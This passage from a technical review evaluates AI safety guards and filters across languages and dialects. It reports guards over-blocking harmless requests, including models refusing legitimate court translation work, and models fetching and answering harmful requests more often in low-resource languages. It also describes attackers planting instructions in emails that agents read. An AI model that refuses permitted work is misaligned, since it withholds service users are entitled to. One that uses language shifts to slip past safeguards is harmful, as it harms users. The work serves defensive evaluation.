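| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 55.2% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron guard, 8B | 41.7% | 35.6% |

The paper reports a test set of 354 prompts, 204 unsafe and 150 harmless, but several of these percentages are impossible with those counts. The percentages fit a smaller set of 96 unsafe and 90 harmless prompts, or about 15 of each kind per form of Bangla. That is enough to show a large lead over the other guards but not to rank the six forms.

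The false positive rate understates how many harmless requests go unanswered. When the guard screened requests to TituLLM, a Bangla model that refused nothing by itself, it withheld answers to 42.2% of harmless requests. That is 38 requests on the smaller test set, of which the classifier had labelled only 18 unsafe. The other 20 apparently went to review, a step that caught only about five more harmful requests. Review in this experiment meant a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, so an uncertain classification was nearly as bad for the user as an "unsafe" one.

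The guard blocked harmless requests most often when they were in dialect, withholding answers to 73.3% of them, compared with 33.3% in standard Bangla. It stopped every harmful dialect request in the same test, so its only errors on dialect were blocking harmless requests. But the dialect prompts came from a separate collection built for hate-speech detection, so their subject matter may account for some of the difference. The classifier also takes the form of Bangla as an input, so a live system would have to identify the form first.

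### Dialect in image-generation filters

In an August 2026 audit titled *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim tested how three text filters handle the same content in different dialects. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image-generator prompts in each of five varieties of English, then ran the 23,080 rewritten prompts through NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares prompts with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API.

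| Variety of English | NSFW-T, recall | NSFW-T, false positives | LatentGuard, recall | OpenAI, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

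NSFW-T flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts in African American and Chicano English as in Standard American English, while OpenAI's filter missed more harmful prompts in all five varieties.

If NSFW-T's scores are roughly normal, as in the threshold example, these rates imply that the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are about 1.6 standard deviations apart in both Standard American and African American English. The scores in African American English have mostly shifted upwards, so a higher threshold for that dialect would correct most of the problem. In Chicano English, the averages are only about 0.9 standard deviations apart, and no threshold would restore the lost separation. Separate thresholds would also require the system to guess each user's dialect, which is unreliable and which many users might resent.

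Kim and colleagues checked whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a language-image model judged them to be as different from the originals as the dialect versions. These typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so its false positives have more to do with dialect than with unusual spelling. Typos had a larger effect on OpenAI's filter, accounting for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of recall it lost in Jamaican English.

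The researchers also retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T. When they trained it only on Standard American text, false positive rates in the dialects differed from the Standard American rate by an average of 11.5 points. With equal amounts of all six varieties, the difference disappeared, and even 1% of dialect text reduced it to about 0.1 points. That figure is probably too optimistic for real users, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect text for both training and testing. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, which makes them easier to separate.

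The lack of native speakers is the audit's main weakness. The researchers translated the dialect prompts back into standard English and found little change in meaning or toxicity, but back-translation cannot show whether anyone would write the prompts that way. A smaller test suggests that the misses also occur in other languages. The recall of OpenAI's filter fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False positives hardly changed in either pair.

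### What vendors mean by "supported"

Model Armor has an optional field where a customer can state the language of a request. According to Google Cloud's *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata*, the service detects the language automatically only if the customer has turned on multi-language detection and left the field empty. If the customer fills it in, the service relies on that entry alone. If the woman in Porto used an app with German menus that filled the field from its menu language, Model Armor would treat her Portuguese question about aphids as German.

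Google has tested the harm filters in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean, and says that quality may vary in other languages. A release note from March 2026 mentions a translation process for non-English requests, so at least part of the service seems to check a translation of the request. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists multi-language detection as unavailable in eight countries, including India, Japan and Brazil, when a customer requires data to stay within the country. Customers can restore the feature by lifting that requirement.

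Customers of Google Cloud's Model Armor choose among three thresholds: high confidence only, medium and above, or low and above. The *Model Armor overview* recommends starting general harm filters at the high setting and testing them on representative requests. The results from Du and colleagues suggest that "high confidence" may not mean the same thing in every language, so the test requests need to cover each language.

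AWS defines its terms more precisely. For Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, "supported" means that AWS has tested the filter in a language but not tuned it, and "optimized" means that it has done both. AWS lists 84 languages and script variants for the standard tier's content filters, 17 of them optimized. The classic tier's three languages are all optimized, and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests that tier for applications that mainly use them, though users don't always write in the languages an application is designed for.

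The lists also distinguish between scripts. Russian in Latin letters is on the standard tier's list for content filters. Hindi in Latin letters is only on the list for denied topics, and romanised Bangla is on neither list. A company with Indian customers therefore cannot assume that support for Hindi includes Hindi in Latin letters, which is how many of them type it.

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filtering service, detects the language of a text automatically. Microsoft has trained and tested its main harm filters on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in other languages. But it marks more than 100 entries in its language table as supported, including Hindi in Latin letters and "Unknown language". "Supported" here probably means only that the service accepts the text and returns a result.

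None of these language lists gives recall or false positive rates. A supported language could have the 98% recall of language A or the 63% of language B. All three companies advise customers to run their own tests. To measure a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a customer needs roughly 250 harmful examples for each language, script or dialect in which its users write.

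## How verdicts change with the language of the request

When an operator tests a guard in several languages, the first figures to compare are recall and the false positive rate in each one. A guard with a recall of 90% in English and 60% in Swahili misses harmful requests four times as often in Swahili. Averaging recall across languages easily hides this gap. If the guard also reaches 90% in eighteen other languages, adding Swahili lowers the average by only 1.5 points.

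### The gap between the best and worst language

The simplest summary of unequal treatment is the gap between the best and worst languages on one measure. Chance alone produces a gap, even when a classifier's true error rate is the same in every language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston simulated a classifier with a 10% error rate in each of ten languages. The best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test texts per language, and by 4.6 with 400. Testing more languages widens the gap, because each added language is another chance of an extreme result.

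The margin of error for such a figure is usually estimated by resampling the test texts many times, but this method is unreliable for gaps between languages. In simulations with a true gap of 10 points, the 95% interval contained the true gap only 64% to 76% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages instead, which shows how large a gap to expect by chance if the classifier treats them all alike. An observed gap of 12 points is weak evidence of unequal treatment if the shuffled results average 9.

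They also estimate that a tester needs about 200 texts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the others have a 10% rate. Detecting a 15% rate takes about 800. Harmful and harmless texts each require this many, so testing ten languages for the smaller difference takes about 16,000 texts.

### Why a classifier can be consistent and wrong

Another measure is the consistency score, the share of parallel texts that a classifier labels the same way in two languages. Yang and colleagues calculated it for MrGuard and several other guards by comparing English requests with their translations. They report that MrGuard's training improved consistency without rewarding it directly. But they treated every request in that test set as harmful, which ties consistency closely to recall. A guard that catches 90% of the harmful requests in each of two languages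 must give at least 80% of them the same label in both.

*IndicSafe* (2026) uses a stricter version, the share of prompts for which all translations get the same label. This score falls quickly as languages are added. If each of ten translations matches the English verdict 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten match for only about 60% of prompts.

The consistency of verdicts across languages is easy to measure because it needs no labels. An operator can translate a batch of real requests and count how often the verdict changes. If both versions of a request mean the same thing and fall under the same policy, a changed verdict shows that at least one of the two is wrong. Matching verdicts are much weaker evidence that the classifier is right, because both may be wrong.

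The classifier from the first section flags 80 of 100 harmful requests and 45 of 900 harmless ones. If it flagged nothing in a second language, its verdicts in the two languages would still agree on 20 harmful and 855 harmless requests, for a consistency score of 87.5%, even though it would offer no protection in the second language. If it flagged nothing in the first language either, the score would rise to 100%.

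In *HerHealthEval*, Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to classify women's health questions in English, French and Arabic as either routine or needing a doctor, then tested it on 540 matched questions per language. In both French and Arabic, the model labelled 99.4% of the questions that needed a doctor as routine. Its French and Arabic verdicts agreed 99.1% of the time because it labelled nearly every question routine in both languages. Accuracy hardly revealed the problem because most of the questions were routine. In French, it fell from 68.5% before the training to 64.6% afterwards.

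The problem was in the training labels. The researchers had labelled the French and Arabic text using a keyword rule written for English. The rule matched few words in either language, so it labelled most cases routine. When the researchers copied the labels from the English versions instead, the share of missed cases fell to 57.2% in French and 55.8% in Arabic.

### Guards on two multilingual test sets

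In June 2026, Bai, He and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group published *SingGuard*, which includes a large comparison of guards in many languages. It compares their own guard with its rivals on PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. The table gives some of the results on requests, with false positive rates calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts: recall | False positives | F1 | RTP-LX: recall | False positives | F1 |
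|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 2% | 0.72 | 29% | 4% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75% | 3% | 0.84 | 35% | 3% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87% | 9% | 0.88 | 83% | 29% | 0.86 |
| Granite Guardian | 79% | 15% | 0.80 | 93% | 61% | 0.88 |
| SingGuard 8B | 89% | 10% | 0.88 | 86% | 19% | 0.89 |

Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of harmful requests on PolyGuardPrompts and 29% on RTP-LX. On the same two benchmarks, Qwen3Guard's F1 in loose mode fell from 0.84 to 0.52. One possible explanation is that these guards cope with translated text but fail on natural text, since PolyGuardPrompts was machine-translated and native speakers worked on RTP-LX.

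The figures don't support that conclusion, because the two sets differ in more than language. PolyGuardPrompts comes from an English test for guards, while RTP-LX, as *Exstill* (2026) describes it, consists of toxic prompts adapted for 28 languages. About 43% of the requests in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, compared with 75% in RTP-LX. Some guards treat insults as safe by policy, whatever the language.

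Results from Qwen3Guard's two modes suggest that this explains much of the drop. In strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, the model reached an F1 of 0.86 on RTP-LX. It evidently flagged most of the prompts as objectionable but labelled many of them "controversial" rather than "unsafe". Strict mode increased recall but also raised the false positive rate from 3% to 29%.

The results on answers also suggest that the guards can read the languages of RTP-LX. When the guards read the request and the answer together, Llama Guard 3's recall was 57% on PolyGuardPrompts and 64% on RTP-LX, although RTP-LX had been the harder set for requests. Qwen3Guard's F1 in loose mode rose from 0.79 to 0.90. If the guards couldn't read the languages of RTP-LX, these scores would have been lower too.

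F1 is a poor measure of how well guards classify the answers in RTP-LX, though, because about 95% of the answers are harmful. A guard that flagged every answer would score 0.973, the same as Granite Guardian, the best performer. Granite Guardian had a recall of 99.99%, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless answers. SingGuard scored 0.966 while flagging more than 80% of the harmless answers.

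Bai and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing their own model with its rivals, and they chose how to run each one. Other groups' tests of the same guards agree closely on PolyGuardPrompts but not on RTP-LX. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained an F1 for Llama Guard 3 of 0.73 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.64 on RTP-LX. Yang and colleagues had found 0.46 on RTP-LX. For Qwen3Guard 8B on RTP-LX, *BabelSafe* reports 0.79, which is between the loose and strict results in the table. The choice of languages and settings can evidently change a guard's score on RTP-LX greatly, so the recall of 29% is less certain than the 58%.

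Zhao and colleagues also built their own test from official AI rules and guidelines in 13 language settings. Language models wrote the requests directly in each language instead of translating them. Qwen3Guard 8B, which applied its own built-in policy, caught 44% of the plainly worded harmful requests and 4% of those reworded to sound like professional or official enquiries. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant local rule with each request, caught 94% and 72%. Qwen3Guard's low rates therefore reflect the policy it applied more than the language of the requests.

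### Native speakers as the standard

A classifier may score low in one language because it is weak there or because the test is harder. One way to tell which is to give the same test to people who speak the language. Sabadin and colleagues did this in October 2026 for five openly available systems, reusing the verdicts native speakers gave when they checked the test cases while the tests were being built.

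Their texts came from HateCheck, a set of short English statements written to probe hate-speech detectors, and its versions in ten other languages. HateCheck contrasts hateful and harmless uses of the same words, such as a swear word used in an attack on women and in praise of an idea. For each language, the researchers took 138 to 145 statements that express hatred without slurs or swearing, and several hundred harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. A system that judges by vocabulary tends to get both kinds wrong.

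The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The researchers compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers. The two measures are equal for yes-or-no verdicts, but the comparison slightly favours the systems, because a system that ranks texts well can have a high AUC even when its threshold is badly placed.

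In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless statements as hateful. These exceptions therefore reflect the speakers' disagreement with the test's labels more than the quality of the classifiers. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which scored 0.85 against the speakers' 0.90, a difference too small to be reliable.

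The English standard was unusually high because HateCheck's English version kept only statements on which most annotators had agreed. The result hardly changes without English, since 46 of the remaining 50 combinations still fall short.

The table shows how the errors of the two larger guards varied. "Flagged" is the share of harmless statements that the guard flagged, and "missed" is the share of hateful ones that it let through.

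| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, flagged | Missed | PolyGuard, flagged | Missed | Native speakers' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% | 0.92 |

Both guards flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi. A classifier that recognises little in a language flags little of anything, so a low false positive rate alone does not show that it works well for speakers of that language. In the extreme case, the word list flagged no Hindi statements at all, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the test is in Latin letters.

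An audit of Qwen3Guard 8B's false positives alone would have found no sign of unequal treatment across languages. Its false positive rates differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst language, about the same as the 11.6 points expected by chance. Its miss rates differed by 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance.

A classifier can also do badly on both measures in the same language, as PolyGuard did in Arabic. It flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate than in any language except Hindi, so changing the threshold would not fix both problems. Native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on the Arabic statements, which suggests the statements were not unusually obscure.

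The differences between languages were wider in larger models. From the small Qwen3Guard to the 8B version, average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and it stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. The gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29. PolyGuard's gap was 0.33, even though its training data includes both Arabic and Hindi.

Developers built the three guards to screen requests to an assistant, but these results come from testing them on statements. PolyGuard received each statement as if a user had sent it to a chatbot. The statements are also artificial, and each language's hateful ones come from only about 20 templates, so chance alone can produce such large gaps. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the test may understate the differences that speakers of low-resource languages face.

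### Whether harmful behaviour travels better than vocabulary

Based on these failures, Sabadin and colleagues propose that classifiers should look for harmful behaviour, such as demanding money or isolating someone from their family, because people do these things in every language while the words differ. One of their examples is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming when an adult stranger sends it to a child but innocent when an older sibling sends it about a surprise present.

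The experiment shows that five existing systems fall short of native speakers. The researchers did not test whether the proposed system, built around behaviour, would do better or perform more evenly across languages. Testing that would require matched harmful and harmless conversations in several languages, and they know of no public set of this kind for grooming, coercion or scams.

The proposal may not remove differences between languages, since a classifier still has to understand Arabic to notice that someone is asking for secrecy in Arabic. The grooming research behind the proposal is almost entirely in English, and much of it is based on conversations between offenders and adults posing as children. Judging behaviour also requires more context than judging a single message, so the system would have to read more of people's private conversations. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq,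 a company that develops detection systems of this kind, although they tested none of its products.

### Changing only the language of an instruction

Comparisons of whole test sets can't fully separate the effect of language from differences in content. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, October 2026) came closer to separating the two with a test called LinguaGuardBench. It covers agents, which are assistants that use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out tasks. Before each action, a guard reads the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed action, then decides whether to block that action. A major threat is text that an attacker plants in an email or web page, hoping the agent will obey it.

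The researchers took 1,220 recorded steps from an existing English test, 868 of them safe and 352 unsafe. The steps belong to tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and come from 58 user instructions. The researchers translated only these instructions, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left the actions, tool results and labels unchanged, so any change in a guard's verdict on a step must come from the translated instruction or the guard's own randomness.

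Two controls help to tell these apart. The first is a placebo, the English instruction with trivial changes to its spacing. The second is a set of six English rewordings, including a terse version, a polite one, one with typos and one by a human writer. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from those on the original English. Subtracting the placebo's flip rate leaves the part that random variation does not explain:

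adjusted flip rate = flip rate after translation − flip rate after placebo

ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the instructions were in Swahili and 1.6% under the placebo, so its adjusted flip rate was 10.5 percentage points.

The study lists 19 guards, but one is a control and another, gpt-oss-120b, has no results for the translations. The table gives average adjusted flip rates, in percentage points, for nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

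| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four guards built for agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The effect was larger in languages with fewer resources. Amharic is also the only one of the five that doesn't use the Latin alphabet, so its script may account for some of the effect in that language. The guards built for agents were the least stable, perhaps because their developers trained and tested them on English material.

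Rewording the instructions in English changed verdicts much less than translation did. No general-purpose model's flip rate rose more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate, and every guard that reacted to rewording reacted more to translation. That difference is the study's best evidence that the guards were responding to the language and not just to unfamiliar phrasing.

### Over-blocking and missed attacks

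The next table gives the change in five guards' error rates from their English results, in percentage points, because a flip rate doesn't show whether the new verdicts are better or worse.

| Guard | Measure | English | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5, 30B | False positive rate | 33.8% | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4, 12B | False positive rate | 30.3% | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
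| ShieldAgent, 7B | False positive rate | 43.8% | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Nemotron Nano, 9B | Recall | 54.0% | −3.1 | −4.5 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| Safiron, 8B | Recall | 41.2% | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −3.1 |

Mid-sized open models, with 12 to 30 billion parameters, tended to block more safe steps when the instructions were not in English. Nemotron 3.5, for example, blocked about 43 more of the 868 safe steps with Amharic instructions than with English ones. Only smaller guards missed significantly more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, caught about 190 of the 352 unsafe steps in English and about 164 in Amharic.

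Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe the link with size as a tendency, and it has clear exceptions. TS-Guard, with 7.6 billion parameters, blocked more safe steps in German and Turkish. ShieldAgent blocked fewer safe steps in all five languages without a significant loss of recall, so translation improved its results.

The guards' results in English may explain the pattern as well as their size does. Gemma 4 12B caught every unsafe step in English but also blocked 30% of the safe ones. A guard that blocks so much has a wide margin before it starts to miss attacks. The guards that lost recall had all caught fewer than 90% of attacks in English, so more of the attacks they caught were probably borderline. Testing the guards at thresholds that gave them similar English recall would help separate the two explanations.

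Of the 77 combinations of guard and language, 39 showed a statistically significant change in recall or the false positive rate. With two measures per combination, chance alone would produce seven or eight such combinations. But the margins of error are probably too narrow, because they treat the 589 recorded tasks as independent when only 58 instructions changed.

A few of those instructions account for much of the effect. When a request to recommend a highly rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. For an Amharic request to show unread emails, Nemotron 3.5's blocking rate rose from 36% to 93%. Rates also fell in some cases, as when TS-Guard's dropped from 92% to 33% for one long Swahili request. Long requests that list several tasks often caused trouble, so an operator with limited time could start by testing translations of those.

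Part of the effect may come from a mismatch that the test creates. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's earlier reasoning restates the user's request in English, while the request is now in another language. TS-Guard's adjusted flip rate was 4.1 points on those steps and 2.4 on the rest, which is consistent with the mismatch causing some of the flips. Nemotron 3.5 showed the reverse, with 1.8 points on steps with a restatement and 2.8 on the others, which suggests that it treated the foreign language itself as a sign of harm. The researchers had predicted that verdicts would change mainly on steps without a restatement, and they developed the mismatch explanation after seeing the data. An agent that reasoned in the user's language would avoid the mismatch, but the benchmark includes no such agent.

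The study also has weaknesses in its low-resource languages. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those translations with two language models and by translating the text back into English. The researchers added both languages, and most of the smaller guards, after their pre-registered tests. They did not test any remedies, such as translating the request before passing it to the guard.

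### A stable guard that ignored the request

The language of the request hardly changed the verdicts of the most capable models. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant change in recall or false positives in German, French or Turkish, and its adjusted flip rate was at most 1.1 points. GLM 5.2 had one significant change, a 1.1-point fall in its false positive rate in French. Neither model was tested in Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in all five languages and gave the same verdicts in each as in English.

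Gemini's stability does not show that it understood the requests equally well in every language. As a control, Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran Gemini with the user's request removed. Its verdicts matched those of the normal version in all 3,660 cases (three runs of the 1,220 steps). Both versions caught 97.7% of the unsafe steps and blocked 1.2% of the safe ones. The recorded steps evidently contained everything the model needed, so it could have ignored the request or failed to understand it and scored the same. Gemini had also produced the translations, which might have favoured it, though that matters little if its verdicts don't depend on the request.

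Changing the language of a request can't affect the verdict of a guard that ignores the request. But some actions are safe only because the user asked for them. If an agent is about to send €500 to a new account, the guard has to determine whether the user requested the payment or an attacker planted the instruction in an email. If the agent's notes don't make that clear, the guard has to read the request, so its accuracy in the user's language matters.

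## When the answer is in another language than the request

A source-language check runs before the system writes anything, so one verdict should cover every output language. This works only if the verdict does not depend on which output language the user asks for, which an operator can test directly.

### Testing whether the output language matters

Split the request into c, the question itself, and ℓ_T, the instruction that names the output language T. The check is invariant to the output language if, for any two output languages T and U,

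label f(c, ℓ_T) = label f(c, ℓ_U)

The classifier should label the question about aphids safe whether the woman in Porto adds "in German" or "in Finnish", and it should label a request for help with arson unsafe whatever the output language. This assumes that the operator applies one harm policy to all output languages. An operator who blocks Holocaust denial only in text for German readers would want some verdicts to depend on the output language.

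If the user picks the output language from a menu and the classifier never receives that choice, the condition holds automatically. But many users type the instruction into the request, where the classifier reads it. If harmful requests in its training data asked for answers in Zulu more often than harmless ones did, the classifier may have learned to treat the word "Zulu" as a sign of harm. This could change the verdict on a request near the threshold, for example by raising its score from 0.49 to 0.51.

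To run the test, an operator takes a set of requests, adds the instruction for each output language in turn, and changes nothing else. Some classifiers change their verdicts from one run to the next, so the operator needs a baseline like the placebo that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used. In their study, GLM 5.2 changed 6.6% of its verdicts when the instructions were in German, but it also changed 6.1% under the placebo. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that without such a baseline, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of four models that judge safety against a written policy. Small changes to the text can still have real effects. In the same study, moving a policy's exceptions to the front without changing their content flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above the baseline.

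*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) defines the label flip rate as the share of texts for which at least one rewording changes the verdict. Like the consistency score in *IndicSafe*, this rate depends on how many versions the operator tests, so the average share of changed verdicts per language is easier to interpret.

Stable verdicts can still be wrong, as with the classifier that labelled nearly every French and Arabic health question routine. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give all rewordings of an English answer their average score. The guards changed their verdicts less often but drifted towards rating everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate test fell by about 1%. The test therefore needs labelled requests, both harmful and harmless.

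### The nearest measurements

No published study appears to have run this test on a separate harm classifier. The closest evidence comes from assistants that refuse or carry out a request themselves. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) took 100 passages about sexual and violent offences from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, prepared each in German, French, Italian and English, and asked five open models to translate or summarise it. Court staff do this work every day, so every refusal was a mistake. Only two models refused more than 0.2% of the translation requests.

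| Refusals by output language | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |

Llama refused seven times as often when the output was French as when it was German. GPT-OSS varied less and refused most often when the output was Italian, so the effect of the output language depends on the model.

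These rates do not completely isolate the effect of the output language. Because the requests are for translations, the German column has no German passages and the French column has no French ones. The instruction was in the output language for half of the requests and in the passage's language for the other half, and instructions in the passage's language raised the odds of a refusal by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A classifier may well react less to the output language than an assistant does, because it only reads the word "French" while the assistant has to write the French text.

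The instruction can also be in a different language from the rest of the request, as when a user ends a Portuguese message with "auf Deutsch, bitte". Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied similar mixtures in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They took 190 harmful English requests and translated either the words that tell the assistant what to produce or the words that describe the harmful act. For Mistral Small 4, the refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on which part was in Spanish. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was less than two points in both Spanish and Chinese. Three of the four differences for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek were about five points, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two parts also differ in length, so the amount of translated text may explain some of the effect.

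### Three languages in one exchange

The most detailed evidence on harmful requests comes from an October 2026 study of assistants that can fetch web pages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy paired each of 296 harmful requests with the address of a page that gave direct help with the harmful act. If the model chose to fetch the page, it received a stored copy and wrote an answer, which GPT-4o rated as harmful or not.

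The researchers varied the languages of the request, the page and the answer separately. The requests were in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The pages and answers were in only the first five. The researchers tested ten models: four small open ones (3 to 14 billion parameters), two mid-sized open ones (27 and 31 billion) and four closed ones (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1). The closed models are all well behind today's best.

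To test the effect of the answer language, they kept the request in English, translated the page, and told the model to answer in either English or the page's language. They compared the cases in which the same model had fetched the page under both instructions. In the four closed models, requiring the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%. The table breaks this down and adds the open models.

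| Models | Page language | Harmful, English required | Harmful, page's language required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Chinese or Hindi | 51.9% | 64.2% |
| Closed | Igbo or Swahili | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Mid-sized open | Chinese or Hindi | 53.8% | 66.3% |
| Mid-sized open | Igbo or Swahili | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| Small open | Chinese or Hindi | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Small open | Igbo or Swahili | 78.6% | 65.4% |

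Almost all of the increase in the closed models came from Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4.1's rate fell by 21.7 points in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three languages. About half of the newly harmful answers replaced refusals. The way GPT-4o rates foreign text explains little of the rise, because the figure was still 56.3% when the researchers translated the answers into English and had GPT-4o rate them again.

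The experiment can't rule out that some of the extra harm comes from easier copying rather than from weaker safeguards in Chinese or Hindi. A model that answers in the page's language can copy from the page, while a model that answers in English has to translate it. Translating the page with no instruction about the answer did not increase harm in the closed models, but they still nearly always answered in English.

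The matched comparison also overstates the change in total harm. The closed models produced 1,914 rated answers from fetched pages when required to answer in English and 1,602 when required to answer in the page's language. Claude Sonnet 4's count fell from 595 to 425, while Gemini's barely changed. Over all 4,736 attempts, harmful answers rose from about 17.6% to 19.4%. Missing answers may explain part of the drop in the counts. Any remaining drop would mean that some models treated the same English request differently depending on the output language, which the invariance test is meant to detect.

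### Harmful requests in other languages

Changing the language of the request had a larger effect. With the page in English, the ten models fetched it for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and an average of 67.4% in the other six languages. The closed models fetched it for 39.1% of harmful requests in English, 43.7% in Chinese and Hindi, and 70.9% in the four lower-resource languages. Without the 80 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, these figures fall to 24.9%, 26.6% and 60.2%, so the increase was mainly in the lower-resource languages. Once the closed models had fetched the page, they gave harmful answers 46.5% of the time in English, 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.7% in the other four languages.

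The pattern also held when the user gave no address and the closed models had to choose a page themselves. They tried to fetch one for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and for 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages.

Models might simply fetch more pages for people who don't write in English. To check this, Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones that asked for a summary of the same page. For eight of the models, the table gives the share of requests that led them to fetch the page.

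| Request language | Closed, harmful | Closed, harmless | Small open, harmful | Small open, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.1% | 95.5% | 61.7% | 97.2% |
| Chinese | 44.0% | 96.1% | 68.1% | 96.0% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 94.7% | 83.1% | 96.2% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 96.0% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | 95.3% | 92.2% | 93.7% |

The models fetched the page for nearly all harmless requests in every language, so a general tendency to use the tool does not explain the increase. If declining to fetch counts as flagging a request, the closed models had 61% recall and a 4.5% false positive rate in English, compared with 27% and 4.7% in Igbo. The small models almost stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, even though the test was easy, because a plain request for a summary has little in common with a harmful request.

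### Refusals and failures to understand

An incoherent answer gets the same "not harmful" rating as a refusal, so a model can look safe in a language only because it is bad at that language. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort samples of the non-harmful answers. When the small open models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of their non-harmful answers were refusals, while 51.5% cited trouble with the language or failed to do the task. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% cited language trouble or failed at the task. For the larger open models and the closed ones, in every language, 70% to 91% of the non-harmful answers were refusals.

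The small models often didn't understand the request. When asked to summarise each request in English, they identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 48.4% of Haitian Creole ones and 10.0% of Igbo ones. They gave harmful answers to 52.7% of requests in the four lower-resource languages, down from 64.3% in English. But they still refused only about a quarter of requests, while the share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

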